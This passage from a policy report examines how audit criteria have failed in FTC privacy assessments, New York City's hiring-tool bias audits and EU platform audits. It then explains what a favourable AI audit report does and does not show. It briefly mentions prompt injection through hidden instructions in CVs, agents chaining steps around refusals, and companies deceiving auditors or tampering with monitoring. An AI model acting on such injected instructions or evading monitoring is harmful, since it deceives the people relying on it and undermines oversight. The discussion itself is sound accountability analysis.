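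Some companies want compliance with one set of rules to count in several jurisdictions. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would similarly deem a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

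This would spare companies from proving the same thing to several governments. But a company can sign the code without following it, so a state that accepts the signature has to trust EU regulators to check compliance. SB 53 handles this problem better in the one area where it allows a substitute, critical incident reporting. A developer that opts for a designated federal rule counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets that rule, and breaking the federal rule also breaks California's law. An auditor would still have to test the developer's conduct under wording like this, whereas under the Illinois bill it might be enough to confirm that the developer signed the code.

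## What happened in earlier audits with loosely fixed or self-written criteria?

Weak criteria caused some, but not all, of the problems in three earlier audit schemes. When companies wrote their own criteria for US privacy assessments, the assessors mostly confirmed that a privacy programme existed. New York City prescribed a calculation for hiring tools but set no pass mark; few employers published an audit, and auditors did the calculation in different ways. Auditors of the largest online platforms in the EU have given many negative conclusions, but they have to work out for themselves what some of the legal duties require.

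### Privacy assessments for Google and Facebook

FTC privacy orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 required each company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent outsider assess it. Facebook had to obtain its first assessment within 180 days and another every two years for 20 years, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*.

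FTC officials described these assessments as serious audits. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. A colleague expected one audit to take perhaps six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) compared these predictions with the orders and the published parts of the assessments, and called the results "woefully inadequate". Gray is a lawyer who has worked for the FTC and for DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, but she quotes enough of the documents for readers to judge for themselves.

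The orders contained little that an assessor could test. They required the programme to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and its controls to be "appropriate" to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. This wording did not specify how long Google could keep a search history or which employees could read it.

Google's assessor examined seven points. Google needed a written privacy programme, staff working on it, a process for assessing privacy risks, procedures for dealing with them, and a way to monitor how well the programme worked. It also had to use contractors capable of protecting privacy, and adjust the programme when its business changed. As evidence, the assessor confirmed that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some employees, offered users privacy settings and had a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

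Gray considers the seven points so vague or repetitive that they mean nothing. This is a slight overstatement, since a company with no privacy staff would have failed. She accepts that the points may be enough for a small start-up, but Google had 30,000 employees, and its assessor applied the same seven points to search, email, YouTube and everything else.

### How far the assessors relied on management

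Google and Facebook both chose an attestation engagement, so the assessor gave an opinion on management's written assertions. Management also selected the criteria. Google's assessor concluded that the privacy controls worked well enough "based upon the Google Privacy Program set forth" in an attachment to management's assertion. Facebook's assessor wrote that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria".

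AICPA had published a more detailed set of criteria, the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, which included examples of controls. The FTC's orders required the assessor to use procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession, but this did not make the principles mandatory, because AICPA only recommended them. An assessor could therefore follow AICPA's rules for conducting an attestation and still test a checklist written by the client.

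Those checklists had large gaps. The published parts of the assessments show no sign that anyone traced where users' data went inside or outside the companies. The assessors also did not collect the privacy promises that the companies made outside their official policies. This second gap mattered because the FTC later accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser with a statement that was not part of its official policy. Google's first assessment covered the period in question, but the public version does not mention the case. The FTC released these documents with heavy redactions, so the full version may contain more.

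In 2018, Facebook faced questions about how outside apps had collected its users' data. The company said it had since strengthened its protections, and Courthouse News reported that a released assessment appeared to support this. But an assessor can confirm that a company has a procedure for vetting apps without finding out what any app did with the data.

Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley had described the problem in 2016. In the abstract of his article, reprinted in PogoWasRight's *Article*, he explained that FTC privacy assessments test whether managers' claims are true, and that many people in policy wrongly think they are as rigorous as a formal audit. Regulators understandably use them anyway, because fines can be too small to change a company's behaviour, which leaves officials to rely on monitoring. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* quotes his example of a €150,000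 French fine against Google in 2014.

IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes audits, which use predefined criteria, from assessments, which use a standard set by the assessed company. This distinction is slightly too simple, because an auditor can properly test a company against its own policy. The problem here was that management wrote the criteria specifically for the assessment, in terms so general that the company could hardly fail.

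At about the same time, the Irish data protection authority instead required Facebook to make 45 specific changes. An assessor could have checked each one and reported how many Facebook had made.

### What later FTC orders changed

In 2017 the FTC eventually challenged assessments as too narrow, in a case against Upromise, whose browser toolbar collected users' data. The FTC alleged that the company's assessments left out too much. The resulting order required an expert in website design to certify that Upromise's disclosures met the FTC's rule on clear and prominent wording. Checking this was a much narrower task than judging whether a whole privacy programme is reasonable, and the expert had the right skills for it.

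A federal appeals court struck down an FTC data security order as "unenforceably vague". According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*, the FTC then told its staff to look for ways to strengthen its orders, and later orders gave companies clearer instructions.

In 2019 Facebook accepted a new order and a $5 billion penalty. Its assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook also has to encrypt users' passwords and scan for any stored in readable form. Two assessors who ran that scan on the same systems should get the same answer, but they could easily disagree about whether a privacy program is "reasonably designed".

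### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must calculate the impact ratios described earlier by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer publishes a summary, whatever the result, and tells applicants that it uses the tool.

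Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published anything. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
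|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because many may not have been subject to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an employer has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or never had to comply, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

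So the vaguest criterion in the scheme was the one that decided who needed an audit, and the employers applied it themselves.

### Why the published ratios looked so good

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below the 0.8 rule of thumb. But they report that auditors interviewed for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8, and that several described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

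An employer can save money by withholding a bad result. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Federal officials and rejected applicants can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence of discrimination.

A larger study seems to contradict the first one, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted low ratios. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, whereas Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, so an audit with 19 good ratios and one bad one is part of their 53 per cent. All the low ratios in the larger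 study involved race, either alone or in combination with sex.

### One formula, several answers

The city's definition compares each group with the most selected one, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits. Most of these occurred because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The city lets auditors leave out ratios for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and an auditor might conclude that such a small group should not be the comparison either.

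In an invented example that shows how much this can matter, Pacific Islanders make up 1 per cent of the applicants and have the highest selection rate.

| Group | Selection rate | Ratio if Pacific Islanders are the comparison | Ratio if white applicants are the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| White | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Black | 42% | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is well below 0.8 on the first reading and above 0.8 on the second. Both readings have merit, since the first follows the city's definition and the second avoids judging the tool by a handful of people whose high rate may be due to chance.

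In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, which also makes the results less certain. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift a result. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

A hypothetical tool selected 50 per cent of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.80. Another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate was 32 per cent (40 of 125) and the ratio was 0.64. If all 25 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate was 52 per cent (65 of 125) and the ratio was 1.04.

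With these bounds, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, 28 per cent of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

Auditors also had wide discretion over the data. They could use invented "test data" if the employer had too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In at least one case the auditor drew applicants' scores from a random number generator. Such scores come out roughly equal for every group, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the real tool treats those groups. The rules also allow several employers to pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants.

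Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that an auditor may exclude whole periods of past data as long as the report discloses the exclusion. The rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The criterion audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* was one firm's attempt to fill in these details.

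One auditor declared that tools had "passed", although the city has no pass mark. It passed some tools for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### The review of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

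Part of the gap arose because city officials did not use the city's workbook for such reviews or consult its technology office, which could have advised them. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt say the Comptroller found problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. An official can check in minutes whether a summary was posted, but judging whether an auditor used suitable data takes expertise, and the rules offer little help.

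The 32 companies also came from studies of employers that had published audits, so they could not have included an employer that used a hiring tool and published nothing. The city depended mostly on complaints to catch those employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of them never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

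Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under this law and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. The city denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It also declined to look for violations beyond complaints, which leaves the largest gap open. However, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement under the agency's commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC.

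### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover many subjects, including illegal content, advertising and recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees.

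*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the three opinions the act allows: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then explains how it will respond, as Google (2025) did after its second audit.

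On 20 October 2023 the European Commission issued a delegated regulation that adds detailed rules for carrying out these audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which discusses the draft, explains that auditors have to describe what they examined and how. The regulation also requires a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. It does not supply a benchmark for every duty, so where it has none, the auditor must adopt the platform's or come up with another.

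The rules on recommender systems show how much this leaves to the auditor. Article 38 requires a very large platform to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, so it does not use what the platform has inferred about the user. An auditor can check fairly easily whether that version exists. Where users have a choice of versions, Article 27(3) requires the setting to be "directly and easily" accessible from the part of the screen where the recommendations appear. The article doesn't specify how many taps that allows, so the auditor has to decide.

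Two auditors could reasonably read these duties differently and reach opposite opinions on the same app. One might accept any setting within two taps of the feed, while the other might ask 50 people to find the setting and object when only 31 succeed within a minute. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the duties in reports from the first round of audits, in which EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Readers comparing such reports need to look at each firm's test as well as its opinion.

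### What the platform audits found

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 services had audits in 2024 and that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. These auditors were more willing to report failures than the FTC assessors were, even though the platforms chose and paid them. Some of the act's duties are definite, which probably helped, because an auditor can hardly approve a notice that the platform never published. But the count does not show how serious the failures were, since it includes any report with even one negative conclusion about a minor duty.

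X, formerly Twitter, is the best-known case of two firms auditing the same platform. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other firms and gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired BDO for the second round, which DSA Observatory presents as a response to the criticism. The timing is consistent with that explanation, although companies also change auditors over price or workload.

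FTI and BDO laid out their reports differently. FTI's, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), follows the act's headings and begins with the service, the provider and the scope. BDO's, published by X (2025), is in the style of an accountant's assurance report, with a statement by X's management, then BDO's tests and their results. A management statement is normal in such a report and need not weaken it, but given the FTC's experience, a reader should check whether BDO took its criteria from the act or from X.

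For some duties, an industry code now provides the missing benchmark. The EU's code of practice on disinformation began as a voluntary agreement and became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes it as a "relevant benchmark" for Article 35, on reducing systemic risks. Signatories must also have the commitments they accept audited every year. The code gives auditors more detail to work from than the word "risk" does, but platforms can decline to sign, and those that do sign choose their commitments.

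Not every platform publishes its audit on time. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, reports that Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated in 2024, had not published one by December 2025. The newest round came out at the end of 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library where people can use an AI assistant to compare them.

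These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the additional duties. ChatGPT's auditor will have to decide what those duties mean for a chatbot, with even less precedent than the auditors of social networks had.

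### Which of these failures came from the criteria?

If each scheme had had precise criteria and nothing else had changed, Google's assessor would have had to report on more than the existence of a programme, and New York's auditors would all have divided by the same group, so those failures came from the criteria.

Better criteria would not have given New York's auditors better access to data or tools. The law puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent their hiring tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and the tool's inner workings. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors in Groves and colleagues' study also described trouble getting the data they needed. Separately, when applicants skip a question about race, nobody has the answer. The city could still have limited what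 an auditor may conclude when most of those answers are missing.

An auditor can also have access and not use it. Gray quotes a privacy review of Uber in which the reviewers read the company's security policies and interviewed employees, but did no technical audit of its controls. They still concluded that Uber's programme was reasonably designed. A more precise definition of "reasonable" would have helped little unless someone had also tested the controls.

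The misrouted complaints in New York and the city's neglect of its own workbook were failures of enforcement. The yearly audit requirement failed for the same reason. It was clear, but it made little difference while nobody was checking. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, they could match only 13 with a report from 2024.

The effect of depending on the client is harder to isolate. X could replace a critical auditor no matter how precise the law was, and in the Gujarat trial described earlier, auditors chosen and paid by factories reported false readings against fixed legal limits. But platforms paid for the audits that reached nearly all those negative conclusions in 2024, so a paying client does not always get the answer it wants. It probably gets that answer less often when the auditor has to publish a verdict on each duty and a regulator may read it.

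Fixing one of these causes can also make another worse. If the city added a pass mark to Local Law 144, such as a minimum impact ratio of 0.80, and changed nothing else, employers with low ratios would have even more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Before setting a minimum, the city would have to find out which employers use the tools the law covers.

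## What does a favourable report tell its reader?

A company that pays for a voluntary audit can usually keep a bad result to itself, so most of the reports its customers see are favourable. A favourable report can show that the company met certain criteria over a certain period. It rarely shows that the criteria were strict enough or that the AI system is safe, although many readers will assume both.

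### Four claims that readers run together

Suppose the seller of the applicant-screening tool commissions an audit against 15 subcategories of the NIST AI RMF, including MEASURE 2.11 on fairness, and receives this opinion:

*We obtained sufficient evidence to give reasonable assurance. In our opinion, between 1 January and 30 June the company met, in all material respects, the 15 subcategories of the NIST AI RMF 1.0 listed in the appendix, as applied to version 4 of its screening tool.*

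A personnel manager will probably conclude that the tool is fair and safe to use. That conclusion depends on four separate claims:

- The evidence was sufficient for the auditor's opinion.
- The company met the criteria.
- The criteria were adequate, so that a tool that met them would be good enough for this reader's purpose.
- The system is safe, which for an employer includes not discriminating against applicants.

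In a favourable report, the auditor vouches only for the evidence and for the company's compliance with the criteria. The report could be favourable even if the tool had forwarded women at 75 per cent of the men's rate for all six months, because a documented evaluation is enough to meet MEASURE 2.11.

An audit of whether the company kept its own promises has the same limits, since a company that promised only to test for bias has kept its promise even if the tests find bias.

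| Claim | Does an audit against the 15 NIST subcategories support it? | Does an audit against the company's own promises support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was sufficient | Yes, if the reader trusts the auditor | Yes, if the reader trusts the auditor |
| The company met the criteria | Yes, for these 15, this version and these six months | Yes, for the promises precise enough to test |
| The criteria were adequate | Only in part. NIST chose the topics in public, but the company picked these 15 and NIST set no pass marks | No. A company can keep a promise that was too weak |
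| The system is safe | No | No |

An auditor can have plenty of evidence that a company carried out a test, and so give a favourable opinion, even if the test gives only weak evidence about the tool. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System*, written for New York City's hiring law, covers HackerRank's testing of a tool that flags job candidates who may have had outside help with a coding test. The auditors warned that a lack of historical data limited the test dataset and that readers should interpret the disparate impact figures accordingly, but they did not modify their opinion.

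The claim about adequacy is easy to confuse with the accountants' requirement that criteria be suitable. A minimum selection-rate ratio of 0.50 could be relevant, precise, easy to understand and, if the board adopted it a year earlier, free of bias. Yet a tool that forwards women at half the men's rate would meet it. Checking for suitability is a good way to find vague or incomplete criteria, but it can miss lenient ones.

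Safety is harder still, because the auditor has to measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. For example, an auditor might hide instructions in 500 CVs and find that none of them fools the screening tool. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 3 / 500, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an applicant who sends 1,000 such CVs might get six through. The test also doesn't measure the success rate of any kind of attack that the auditor did not think of.

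Adding a minimum ratio of 0.80 to MEASURE 2.11 would narrow the gap, but the employer would still learn nothing about age, disability or security.

### Why two favourable reports may not be comparable

An employer choosing between two screening tools might receive a favourable report on each. Here is how they could differ:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The selection-rate ratio is at least 0.80 | The company evaluated fairness and documented the result |
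| Scope | All types of job | Warehouse jobs only |
| Period | January to June 2026 | March 2025 |
| Level of assurance | Limited | Reasonable |

Seller B's auditor did more work, so B can truthfully advertise the higher level of assurance, but the auditor's finding is less useful. Both reports could be accurate if A's ratio were 0.82 and B's were 0.60. A third seller with a ratio of 0.79 could fail A's criterion even though its tool was much fairer than B's. The employer would do better to ignore the verdicts and ask all three sellers for the same ratio, calculated in the same way for the same kind of job.

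The date of a report matters more for AI than for most products. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want each certificate to name the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and to lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that people do not yet agree on how big a change must be to count as material.

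Buyers cannot expect much uniformity soon. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends that each developer bring in several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. This would help readers a good deal, because if two assessors look at the same model and only one is satisfied, readers have a reason to compare what each required.

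### Reports on a company and reports on a model

A favourable report on an organisation's processes, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is weak evidence of how any one model behaves. Staff can follow a sound procedure, get a bad result and accept it. The auditors may also not have examined that model. If a company runs 40 AI systems and the auditors examine five at random, they have a 12.5 per cent chance of including a single badly behaved one. The certificate still has some value, since a company that checks its systems every month is more likely to notice the bad one eventually.

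The opposite inference, from one model to the whole company, is no safer. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole, and describe four ways it happens.

An auditor may examine a developer's best-known product and miss an internal research model with wider permissions. The developer may keep the same model but relax a filter or connect it to a new tool, so the audited version is no longer in use. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that chains many small steps. A developer that protects its public service well may also protect its model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

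Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of frontier developers should assess the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. That is sensible for catastrophic risks, which could come from a model the public has never seen. An employer who wants to buy one screening tool still needs a test of that tool.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, relies less on what the company says, and can rule out more ways its conclusions could be wrong.

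| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with outside access to several versions of a system and a small amount of internal information | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system, assuming that the company told the truth | Abilities that take skill to draw out of the model, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
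| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with partial access to the system's internals, internal documents and staff | The auditor repeated some of the company's own tests and checked that staff followed the rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and the company has not hidden a major training run | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
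| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, several independent teams and surprise inspections | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, for instance, an auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They intend AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

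They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The assessments that began this autumn do not have AAL labels, so readers have to work out the level themselves. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is about as long as an AAL-1 audit. METR has much deeper, employee-like access at Anthropic, but AAL-3 would also require years of oversight and the authority to examine any part of the company.

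The name of the lowest level, AAL-1, may cause confusion because "limited assurance" already has a meaning in accounting. Brundage and colleagues accept that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would all gain from more demand for such work. But they are candid about the limits of each level, which few sellers are unprompted.

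The levels measure how confident the auditor is, not how strict the criteria are. An AAL-4 audit could show with near certainty that a company blocked 60 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons, as it had promised. A reader worried about such weapons would learn more from an AAL-1 audit that found a block rate of 98 per cent, but would need to see both the level and the criterion to recognise this.

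### Criteria and protocols fixed in advance

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier AI audit to apply criteria, set in advance, for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, security and sound risk management. They want experts to write new criteria for risks that existing standards and company commitments barely cover.

They also recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which the auditor records the questions, the metrics and what would count as success before seeing any results. Fixing a threshold alone is not enough, because an auditor who can choose the metric afterwards can nearly always find one that the tool passes. If a tool that treats women badly has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one fairness metric by luck, and the auditor tries ten unrelated metrics, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Real fairness metrics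 overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a report containing only the metric the tool passed would still be nearly worthless.

Pre-registration seems to conflict with another of the paper's requirements, that auditors be free to change the scope when they discover something unexpected. Medical researchers handle the same problem by reporting planned tests separately from those they added later, and AI auditors could do the same. Auditors who want to keep their test cases secret could publish the criteria and deposit the cases with an outsider until the audit is over.

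Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define the metrics and the conditions for success, rather than just validate an approach the company has already chosen. That would rule out the arrangement in the American privacy assessments, where management wrote the criteria. It would also give auditors a lot of power over their clients, which is hard to justify unless somebody checks whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The paper recommends that funders pay for research on this kind of consistency and other measures of audit quality.

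### Do companies that meet voluntary standards do better?

The research covered so far does not test whether AI companies that follow standards cause less harm, a belief that might lead a buyer to prefer a company with a favourable report despite these limits. The studies of New York's bias audits examined what employers published. Kim and colleagues define an effective assurance method as one with a demonstrable causal link to its intended effects, but two pilots and six expert interviews could not establish such a link. None of this work compared the harm done by systems whose makers met a standard with that done by similar systems whose makers did not.

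Other industries have better data, and the best-known result is discouraging. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a decade of falling public trust and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to join. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all.

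Like the subcategories of the NIST AI RMF, the codes let each company set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed itself every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

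*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They compared how much members and non-members improved from year to year, controlling for differences such as size and how well the public knew the firm. In a second version, they also controlled for any differences between firms that didn't change over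 time.

The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. A customer who took membership as a sign of a clean company would therefore have been wrong on average.

The study measured emissions, which are only one of the things the codes covered and do not show whether a plant was better prepared for an accident. It may also understate the programme's benefit, because members were supposed to help suppliers and customers improve. If this worked, non-members would have become cleaner too.

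Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three kinds of difficulty with such programmes. Adverse selection means that poor performers join to hide among better ones. Moral hazard means that members adopt the programme on paper and skip the work. Free riding means that a firm benefits from the industry's improved reputation while others bear the cost. All three could affect AI. For example, a developer with a bad safety record has more to gain from a certificate than one that customers already trust.

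Certified standards have a better record in at least one large study. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard governs an organisation's processes and sets no limits on results, but outside auditors certify that a facility meets it. Among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

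The outside auditors may not have caused the difference between the two results, because the studies covered different facilities and periods, and neither assigned participants to programmes at random. Still, King, drawing on research on many programmes, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and often use third parties to check it. The chemical industry moved in this direction too. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

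CDT's Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The trial in Gujarat supports her view. Plants there polluted less once auditors reported accurately, but the auditors were reporting to a regulator that could punish a breach of a legal limit.

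Poorly chosen criteria can also keep an audit from doing any good. In September 2026, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* set out eight factors for effective outside assessment and warned that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is New York's hiring law, which appears to have been "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior". According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT also observes that most industry proposals concern catastrophic risks and could miss harms to civil rights. A developer could receive a favourable report on biological weapons risk for a model that discriminates against job applicants, and readers would not learn about the discrimination from the report.

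On this evidence, a favourable report deserves more weight if an outsider did the checking, somebody can penalise a failure, and the criteria include results as well as procedures. A company's statement that it follows a voluntary framework deserves very little weight if nobody outside the company has checked it.

### What a report has to state

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope, including anything the auditor excluded and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds the auditor's methods, the kind of access the auditor had, and the terms of the engagement.

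To judge the criteria used in an audit, and not just the audit itself, the reader of a favourable report also needs to know where each criterion came from, who set each threshold and whether they already knew the result, what the parties left out of the reference standard, and what the auditor measured. The measurements are especially useful because a reader who disagrees with a threshold can apply a different one.

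The opinion on the screening tool could include all of this and still be short:

*We give reasonable assurance that the company met the 15 subcategories of the NIST AI RMF 1.0 listed in the appendix, as applied to version 4 of its screening tool for warehouse jobs at one employer between 1 January and 30 June. The company chose these 15. The appendix gives its reasons for leaving out the other 57, which include those on security.*

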